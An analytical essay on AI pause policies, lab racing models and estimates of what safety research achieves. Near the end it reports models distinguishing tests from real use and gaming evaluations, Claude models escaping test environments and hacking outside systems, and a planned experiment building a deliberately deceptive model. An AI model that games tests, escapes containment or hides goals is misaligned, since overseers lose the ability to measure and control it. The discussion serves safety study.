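Gan compares six rules under ten versions of the safety technology. In some versions, safety research is more or less productive, or improves as models do. In others, knowledge loses value, learning depends on the amount of safety compute, safety work advances capability, or danger continues after the takeoff period. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in all ten. Gan adjusts each rule in each version so that it causes a year's delay, except for the safety floor, which causes none.

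| Rule | Reduction in risk, central case (points) | Worst of ten versions | Best of ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Safety floor of 25%, paid for by customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Risk ceiling, with the lab slowing only at the limit | 10.5 | 24.5-point rise | 73.7 |
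| Age limit on models used for research | 6.8 | 12.1-point rise | 36.0 |

The compute floors reduce risk more than the ceiling in eight of the ten versions. They make the lab learn faster from the beginning, while the ceiling has no effect until the hazard reaches it. The ceiling does slightly better if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, or if learning depends on the amount of safety compute. In both cases, the most useful research happens late.

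This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for a ceiling, which is based partly on the view that late months are worth more. Gan assumes in the central case that safety research doesn't become more productive as AI systems improve, which favors early research.

The comparison is also biased against ceilings, because the lab in Gan's simulation can respond only by slowing down and doing more safety research, not by withdrawing a misaligned model or using safer algorithms. The simulation shows how badly a ceiling can work when companies do only the minimum.

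The ceiling performs especially badly when a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, in which case it raises risk by 23.9 points. A lab at the ceiling then can't just move its research compute into safety, because that would keep raising capability. To slow down enough, it may have to cut safety research as well.

The analyst's choice of what to hold fixed can also determine whether a ceiling raises or lowers risk. If safety research is half as productive and the analyst holds the full-speed risk fixed, Gan's original ceiling raises the risk from 75 percent to 81.6 percent. If the analyst holds the underlying danger fixed instead, the full-speed risk is 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. The lab misses the 12-month deadline in both cases.

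Fixed spending shares can sometimes meet a looser version of both promises. Gan tests a constant split of about 8 percent for capability research, 50 percent for safety and 42 percent for customers. In all ten versions, this split lowers the risk, delays development by no more than 11.5 months and keeps the hazard below 0.5 a month. But that limit is ten times the original ceiling, and customers lose up to 45 percent of their services over two years.

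### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Step hazard stays the same, but capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50, so it is only about 40 percent as fast for a given model and stock of chips. State hazard therefore accumulates for longer at every level of capability, and no new safety knowledge offsets it.

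A safety floor met by cutting customer services doesn't change the risk, because it doesn't delay any model. The age limit on research models raises the risk the most, by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes late in the takeoff period, when the models are most dangerous.

The floors can lower the risk even if safety research is much less productive than the fitted value. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, they lower it by 15.3 points, but at a hundredth, they raise it by 4.6 points.

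An early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, so the lab does research twice as fast when it resumes and spends less time at the dangerous levels near the end. If the pause comes at the start, waiting adds 0.03 of cumulative hazard and the faster finish removes 0.20, so the risk falls by 4.7 points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab waits with a more dangerous model and has less research left to speed up.

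This benefit depends on step hazard staying the same no matter how fast the lab advances. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. Their argument also depends on time spent in dangerous states, but it applies to technology as a whole, so faster growth speeds up protective technologies as well as dangerous ones. They give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) represents the effect of safety measures. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard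 over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving is 14 percent. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

AI resembles the counterexample if safety researchers can make progress with existing models, but not if they must build advanced models to learn how to control them.

### If early lessons stop working

Learn-then-replay depends on lessons from the first model protecting people from the last one. If half of the knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, the productivity bound rises from 0.69 to 1.07, and the policy fails even at the fitted productivity. Another policy might still work, since the minimum that applies to all policies is 0.49 in this version, but Gan doesn't have one. The compute floors are less fragile and reduce the risk by 47 points instead of 59.

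*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a reason to save some of the delay for later. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers have the real system, because they can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. In his model, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress. He therefore often favors developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Unlike Gan's model, his includes the people who would die of disease during a delay, because he aims to maximize the expected lifespan and quality of life of people alive today.

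A monthly ceiling can rule out such a pause. In Gan's example of tripling productivity and fading knowledge, the best one-year pause starts around month 9 and lowers the total risk by 47.9 points. Under a ceiling of 0.15 a month, three times the original, that pause isn't allowed because it wouldn't provide enough lasting protection to keep the final models below the limit. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply, and the best of them lowers the total risk by 43.2 points, almost five points less. Under the original ceiling, no one-year pause complies. Even a pause that started immediately would have to last 35.5 months, nearly three times as long as the deadline allows.

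## How competition between labs changes the result

In Gan's single-lab models, a regulator decides how fast a lab goes and how much it spends on safety. Labs in a race decide both for themselves, and each decision depends on what the lab expects its rivals to do. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Each of n teams has some skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

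Suppose no team knows its own skill or its rivals', and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Every team then picks a safety level of µ/n, capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger hurts the team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

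More knowledge also makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk. Adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

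### When two firms would rather pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

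A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no hazard. A dollar of current yearly profit is then worth

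1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard λ acts like extra discounting, and the dollar is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

The actual hazard may rise as the firms pull away from the threshold, so λ here is an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

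λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.1 a year, the cutoff is 5 percent a year when g = 0.5 and 2 percent when g = 0.8. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth.

These firms count only their own lost profits. At a constant hazard of 4 percent a year and g = 0.5, both would rather race, even though ten years of racing would have a 33 percent chance of ending in disaster. If they also cared about harm to others, they would pace at lower hazards.

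Even when both firms would be better off pacing, neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If its rival keeps racing, a firm that slows gives up growth at the rate α, because the rival's progress eats into its profits anyway. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own behavior, as long as the effective hazard is no higher than (1 − g)α. With made-up values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the three regions are:

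| Equilibrium | Effective hazard per year, g = 0.5 | Effective hazard per year, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, with no lasting joint pacing | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| Either racing or pacing | 5–15% | 2–6% |
| Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 15% | Above 6% |

An agreement could help most in the middle region. In a numerical example from that region, racing is worth 0.345 per dollar of yearly profit, and pacing from a tie would be worth 0.400. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than it gets from racing, so it races. The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. It also has an equilibrium where both firms race forever because neither expects the other to stop.

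Fudenberg and Koh treat g as given, but a joint commitment to safety research could presumably raise it. If the hazard is a constant 3 percent a year above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the firms from the first region to the second, where pacing is possible but not certain. More spending might never make pacing certain. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and not too steeply, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing also becomes less dangerous in that case, because the firms pull away from the threshold very slowly.

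Whether firms race also depends on where they start. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the firms may race even though they would have paced from a safer position.

Both firms in this model also know how large the hazard is. A model of the race by the research organization RAND suggests that incentives will keep favoring speed until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks.

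### When firms can hide their progress

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

Whatever the lag, joint pacing is still impossible when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and still possible when it is above the upper one. When the hazard is between the cutoffs and never exceeds the upper one, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough, and firms that are only slightly better off pacing need to find out about cheating quickly. With the same made-up profit rates, g = 0.5, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the model's longest lag for pacing is about six months if the hazard is 5.5 percent a year, one year if it is 6 percent,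 and almost six years if it is 10 percent.

This makes transparency more useful than it was in the 2013 model, where teams that learned about each other could only respond by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR's have, could shorten or remove the lag.

### The prize and the hazard to others

Gan estimates the size of these forces by placing three labs in the takeoff model he used for a single lab. Each lab chooses a constant share of compute for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A lab keeps its value only if no lab causes a catastrophe, and it also competes for a commercial prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

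The labs accept a month of delay if it removes enough cumulative hazard. If they chose a speed together, they would require a reduction of 0.0025, which offsets the loss from waiting at Gan's discount rate. A lab choosing alone counts only its own third of the labs' losses from a catastrophe. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the required reduction to 0.0075. The chance of losing the prize adds 0.075, so a racing lab requires a reduction 33 times as large as the group would.

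| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the prize remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but the hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that maximizes the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

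Racing raises the risk by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. Removing the prize first eliminates 91 percent of that increase. Removing the prize after the hazard externality eliminates only 39 percent, because the prize has more influence while the externality is present: a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the increase and the hazard externality 35 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 percent and the externality explains the rest.

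These results are partly built in, because Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs put exactly 50 percent of compute into capability research. The calculation does show that the other two forces, discounting and the externality, can't explain such fast development if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, though they can if it is below about 12 percent. So if the 5 to 10 percent medians from surveys of AI researchers are right, the labs in Gan's model would develop AI this fast even without any prize.

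The near-halt under the common rule needs similar caution because the labs' objective leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, so they lose from waiting only through discounting. The rule limited to 12 months of delay is closer to what governments might consider, and it leaves far more risk.

### More labs, or one shared frontier

With the same prize and technology, two labs would put 11 percent of compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk. Four or five labs would put in all 95 percent that isn't reserved for safety, raising the risk to 81 percent. Gan assumes that the total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so all of this increase comes from incentives. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

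In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), however, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness.

In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), competition may lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but it may also lead them to delay so that they can learn from a rival's experiment.

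Merging the labs would remove the contest between them. In Gan's model, so would having every lab publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, so each lab would face the same hazard from its own work as everyone else does. The labs slow to the same 0.06 percent as under the common rule. Real open-source releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. Published findings also help foreign competitors, an effect the model omits.

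### How rivals respond to safety spending

Making development safer gives racing labs a reason to speed up. This is why a 25 percent safety share leaves a 53.6 percent risk in Gan's three-lab race, compared with 46 percent in his single-lab model. The racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

At that point customers get nothing, and the labs accept this only because their payoff ignores customer revenue. Labs that needed the revenue would probably speed up less. But the effect also appears with a 10 percent safety share, where capability research rises to 59 percent and the risk is 67.5 percent instead of 65 percent. It also appears without any new spending. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk is 66 percent at the speed the labs choose, but would be 63 percent at the old speed.

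A rule that sets the safety research share for all labs removes this response. If that share is 25 percent and the labs choose their speed together, the risk is 4 percent.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, teams that check those controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord could reduce risk by improving safety work, but the labs would gain as much as before from going faster.

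### Whether cheaper compute buys safety

A government might try to relieve the pressure by giving labs more resources. Jensen and colleagues model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's odds of avoiding disaster rise with its safety compute to the power a. Its performance rises with the rest of its compute to the power b, and the odds fall with performance to the power θ. If a lab uses c times as much compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

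c^(a − θb).

Cheaper compute therefore makes identical labs safer if a is larger than θb and more dangerous if a is smaller. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a lab starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Doubling its compute without changing the split lowers that chance to about 17 percent if θ = 0.5 and raises it to about 23 percent if θ = 1.5. In the illustrative risk contours, a similar comparison determined whether a constant safety tax was enough.

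A large enough subsidy to a single lab can make the risk as low as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored lab can be careful without falling behind. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. Even subsidizing the lab that fears disaster more can have this effect, because its rival cuts safety to keep up and the careful lab may not be able to offset the cut. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them in general. The result for large subsidies fails if the favored lab wants more capability for its own sake.

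Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk, with the direction changing at a critical number of firms. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from reaching advanced AI, and extra resources can improve safety. Above it, firms race even though the expected value of success is negative.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −1 and winning gives the winner a payoff of 1. If two firms race without a third, the risk is 60 percent, and the third firm's expected payoff is −0.60. If it joins, the risk rises to 62 percent, but it has a one in three chance of winning whenever there is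 no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −0.62 + 0.38/3, or −0.49. It therefore joins, although all three would prefer that nobody raced. This makes a lab's decision to race weak evidence that its leaders think the danger is small.

### When only some labs join

An agreement that leaves out some developers reduces only part of the hazard directly. Suppose three labs contribute equally to a 75 percent risk, and those outside the agreement keep putting half of their compute into capability research. Combining Gan's single-lab and race figures gives:

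| Labs in the agreement | Risk if each member puts 20% of compute into safety, taken from customers | Risk if each member cuts capability research to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 69% | 67% |
| Two | 61% | 55% |
| All three | 51% | 40% |

Each new member lowers the risk by more percentage points than the one before, because the same cut in hazard lowers the probability more when less hazard remains. The last holdout is therefore the most valuable lab to recruit. While it stays out, the risk can't fall below 37 percent, even if the two members create no hazard.

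Members can lower that floor by sharing their safety research. If an outsider could use all the findings from two labs with a 20 percent safety share, the risk would fall from 61 to 51 percent without the outsider spending anything. The outsider might then speed up, as Gan's racing labs do, and cancel some of that reduction.

In the table, outsiders are assumed to keep the same speed when others slow down. In an interview about their paper, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were optimistic that if one company makes a convincing commitment to caution, its competitors will slow down too. Gan finds a much weaker effect. If one of his three labs almost stops capability research, the other two only slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction little more than a quarter as large as the one from a common rule.

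If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, this happens when the prize is less than N(N − 2) times the value a lab keeps without it, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio he assumes, so rivals barely respond to a small slowdown. With five labs it is 15, so a leader that slows down is less likely to get its rivals to follow.

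The coalition's prospects are better if only the most capable system is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, because an outsider then adds no risk until it catches up. If the leader keeps to the safety threshold and the outsider races, a lead equal to G years of full-speed progress lasts G/(1 − g) years. A half-year lead lasts one year at g = 0.5 and two and a half years at g = 0.8. Funding safety research can therefore also help a partial agreement by making the lead last longer. Once the outsider passes the coalition, the hazard depends only on the outsider's system.

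The coalition could try offering the outsider something in exchange for dropping out. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader has reason to share some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, provided the two aren't too close in capability.

Which labs join might also matter. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate many developers among whom successful strategies spread, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize can be won soon, reckless development prevails whenever its risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, although everyone would do better with safe development. Recklessness becomes much less common when a few developers compete with far more rivals than the rest do, so rules for a well-connected minority might change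 how the others behave. But in these simulations, only the reckless developers lose their winnings in a disaster. If a disaster would destroy everyone, recklessness is more attractive relative to caution, and influencing a minority may not be enough.

Outsiders also learn from the leaders, so a real lead could disappear faster than G/(1 − g) implies. Countries inside an agreement face a similar deadline. Gan points out that compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the others would have to respond. In his example, the countries can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9.

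## Evidence on how much risk safety research removes

Whether labs slow down together or alone, the time they gain reduces risk only as much as the safety research they do with it. Gan's results depend heavily on how productive that research is, and his figure for it comes from a guess about a different policy. Others have estimated the same quantity per year of work or per dollar, but none measured it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an analysis for the charity evaluator SoGive, points out that a randomized trial would need several copies of the world with different safety budgets.

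### Estimates per year and per dollar

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about 50 years.

The starting estimate of 50 percent is hard to reconcile with that steady rate. McAleese thinks the risk might have been 90 percent or more without any alignment work. Taken literally, this means the limited work done by 2022 had removed 40 points, as much as the next 40 years of work would. Either the early work was far more productive than later work would be, or 50 percent is just a round number between 10 and 90.

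McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain but thinks they only need to be right to within a factor of ten. That is precise enough to answer one of the paper's questions, whether to delay superintelligence even though it could protect people from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Those disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, so the delay would reduce total risk even if alignment research were a thousand times less productive than McAleese thinks. But estimates that could be off by a factor of ten are far too imprecise for choosing between a safety share of 5 percent and one of 20 percent.

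A fall in risk from 50 to 49 percent cuts the hazard by about 3 percent. Gan's fitted cut of 8.3 percent a month compounds to 64 percent a year, which would lower McAleese's 50 percent to 22 percent after one year. Both estimates could be right, since Gan's year begins when AI can already fully automate coding, while McAleese's average starts with the models of 2022.

*Thresholds* estimates the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The author guesses that the AI safety community has lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points so far. The other inputs are a community of 300 to 10,000 people, a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and an average career of 3 to 7 years. Together these give $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

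Most of that 700-fold range comes from the guess about risk reduction. Knowing the reduction exactly would narrow the range to roughly 40-fold, assuming each input has a lognormal distribution. The author chose 2 points as a reasonable upper limit without calculating it from data. SoGive suspected that the reduction could be larger and the community smaller, either of which would make the research look cheaper.

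The simulation's mean cost of $94 billion per basis point is also easy to misread, because it is inflated by a few runs in which the research achieves almost nothing. The mean effect is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which corresponds to about $7 million per basis point. The mean effect is the better measure for someone who wants the largest expected fall in risk, although it depends heavily on the most optimistic runs.

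*Thresholds* also cites an illustration from the research organization Rethink Priorities, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6 percent. The post converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but if the 0.6 percent means percentage points, the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million.

Here are these estimates in the same units, along with what Jones's baseline curve implies for spending a year's GDP:

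| Estimate | Basis | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Fit to a forecasting group's worked example | $0.5 million |
| McAleese | One person's guess | $1 million |
| *Thresholds* | Guess about the whole community's effect | $27 million (range $1.8 million to $1.25 billion) |
| Rethink Priorities | Illustration | $133–333 million |
| Jones | Assumed curve | $1.2 trillion |

The first two rows required extra assumptions. For McAleese, the conversion divides the world's 2024 spending on AI safety, roughly $100 million, by 100 basis points. For Gan, it uses the earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, about $147 million a month, assumes a starting risk of 75 percent, and leaves out salaries.

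Jones's figure is so high partly because it averages over a sum thousands of times larger than anyone has spent, and partly because the starting risk is only 1 percent. The other estimates also differ widely. An extra $1 billion would lower the risk by 10 percentage points according to McAleese, 0.4 points according to the *Thresholds* median, and 0.03 to 0.08 points according to Rethink Priorities. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* acknowledges that its own cost-effectiveness estimate depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk.

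Some published figures that look like the cost of reducing existential risk are estimates of what the reduction is worth. *Thresholds* cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. That seems to be the price at which reducing existential risk would still beat spending on global health. *Thresholds* compares treating such a figure as a cost to overpaying for headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone who uses them all day, but nobody should pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

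### What a tenfold increase would do

Even a perfect estimate of what today's spending achieves wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of a much larger budget. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and doubling safety spending would lower it to 45 percent. What happens at ten or a hundred times today's spending depends on the form of the returns:

| Assumption about returns | Risk at 2× spending | Risk at 10× | Risk at 100× |
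|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each extra dollar removes the same amount of risk | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Exponential: each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard | 45% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| Logarithmic: each doubling removes the same amount of risk | 45% | 33% | 17% |
| Power law: each doubling removes the same fraction of the hazard | 45% | 35% | 23% |
| Threshold at five times today's spending | 50% | 0% | 0% |

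McAleese expects diminishing returns to slow progress, and more researchers and more relevant models to speed it up, and guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, leaving progress linear in time. Gan's model is exponential in safety knowledge, and Jones's is exponential in dollars, except for the risk that money can't remove. Cotton-Barratt predicts the relationship in the logarithmic row in an essay on unknown difficulty.

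The logarithmic and power-law forms are hard to tell apart at ten times today's spending. At about a thousand times today's spending, the logarithmic form predicts no risk, while the power law still leaves 15 percent.

Models of how a funder should time its spending can instead use an S-shaped curve, where additional research achieves little at first, a lot in the middle and little again near the end. A funder on the flat early part may do best to save its money, while one close to the steep part should spend quickly. A tenfold increase in spending could achieve almost nothing or almost everything that research can, depending on where the world is on the curve.

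### Why the next dollar differs from the average

Most of the estimates above are averages, but a funder deciding on the next grant needs the marginal return. Suppose the risk removed grows with the square root of spending, and the first $1 billion removed one percentage point. The average cost is then $10 million per basis point, but the marginal cost is $20 million. After $10 billion of spending, the average cost is $32 million and the marginal cost is $63 million.

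In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply with AI safety research, which they valued at the $3 billion margin. Their confidence that preparation does more for the long-term future depended on how much had already been spent on it. It was at least 99 percent for the first dollars. For the 30-millionth dollar, it was about 88 percent in a model based partly on a poll of conference participants, and about 50 percent in a model with one author's own inputs.

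*Thresholds* uses the average for the whole safety community as a benchmark for new researchers. The author argues that MATS, a selective program that trains and mentors them, probably does at least as well as the average, since a few outstanding people may account for most of the community's impact. That is plausible for a small program with many applicants, but less so for a tenfold expansion, which would have to accept many of the people MATS now turns down.

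The $27 million figure also counts only the benefits of safety work. The author worries that the community may have increased the danger by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and notes that the related rationality community was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those effects were large, the community could have raised the risk overall.

Money also takes time to become useful research. McAleese notes that more researchers can work on separate problems in parallel, but each may become less productive as the field grows. If research output rises with spending to the power of 0.3, ten times the money produces only about twice as much research. The risk in the exponential row of the table would then fall to 45 percent instead of 17 percent.

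A lab can expand its safety work faster by reassigning current employees than by hiring. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was seconding 150 product engineers to focus primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Good engineers can probably start fixing insecure systems within weeks, but they would likely need much longer to contribute to an unsolved research problem, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers.

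Researchers could measure part of this step by comparing applicants a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, as *Thresholds* suggests. The difference in their later work would show how much research the fellowship adds, but not how much that research lowers the risk.

### Why a better test score isn't a lower risk

If safety research works, each generation of models should misbehave less often than the one before. Developers can test for this, but the results are becoming harder to trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

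Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognizes 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 1 percent. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.25 percent, a fourfold improvement with no gain in safety.

Even if models couldn't recognize tests, their scores would provide little evidence about rare disasters. A model that passes 3,000 test tasks without a failure could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks, which is roughly the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The number of failures also depends on how much the model is used, so if the failure rate halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures.

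Real incidents avoid some of these problems, but they have more than one cause. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. The company blamed its operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since isolated its test environments better and added a system that blocks escape attempts. If there are fewer incidents next year, the reason may be better aligned models or stronger barriers. Stronger barriers reduce risk, but they might not hold against a much more capable model.

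According to Mathur, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing them surely helped, but nobody can convert a count of fixed problems into a reduction in risk without knowing how many problems remain and how serious they are.

### Whether current models make the research more productive

Amodei argued in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight." He believes that slowing down to gain an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He would also use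 it for better operations, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The argument is reasonable, and McAleese made a similar one in 2022. Researchers who study the wrong kind of model may learn little about superintelligence, so their work should become more relevant as the technology gets closer. But this only suggests that research has become more productive, possibly from a very low level. McAleese's guess implies that a year of research removed 3 percent of the hazard in 2022. If research has become ten times as productive since then, a year would now remove about 25 percent, which is still well below Gan's 64 percent.

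"Greatly reduce" also covers a wide range of reductions. Halving the hazard over two years would require a productivity of 0.029 a month in Gan's units, a third of Gan's fitted value. Cutting it by 90 percent in one year would require 0.19, more than twice the fitted value. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small," but again gave no number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely at all.

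AI could also make safety research more productive by doing some of it. In a 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin asked Cotra, who now works at METR, whether the AI companies' plan to use AI to make AI safe is reasonable, and remarked that it sounds circular. In two early examples from security, Anthropic has pre-release models try to escape its test environments so that it can fix the weaknesses they find, and it uses Claude to help write replacements for outside software.

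Those gains may not extend to all safety research. If AI speeds up half of a project tenfold and the other half not at all, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Finding a security hole is unusually well suited to automation because it's clear whether the model got out. It's much harder to check an argument that a future model won't deceive anyone. The same tools also speed up capability research, so a safety team that works twice as fast may have only half as long before the next model arrives.

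### Observations that would narrow the estimate

Gan had to assume how quickly safety knowledge loses its value, but labs could start measuring it now by testing how well safety methods carry over to stronger models. A lab could take a method for detecting deception, apply it unchanged to the next few generations of models, and record how much it still catches. If it catches 90 percent of cases in the model it was designed for and 85 and 80 percent in the next two, early research is a good investment. If it catches 90, 40 and 10 percent, most of that research will be out of date by the time the danger is greatest.

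Another would be the cost of finding faults that researchers have planted. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting where the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger presented a plan to build a version of Claude whose secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see which techniques removed the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that ordinary training might remove simple deception because deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, they wouldn't know whether they had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

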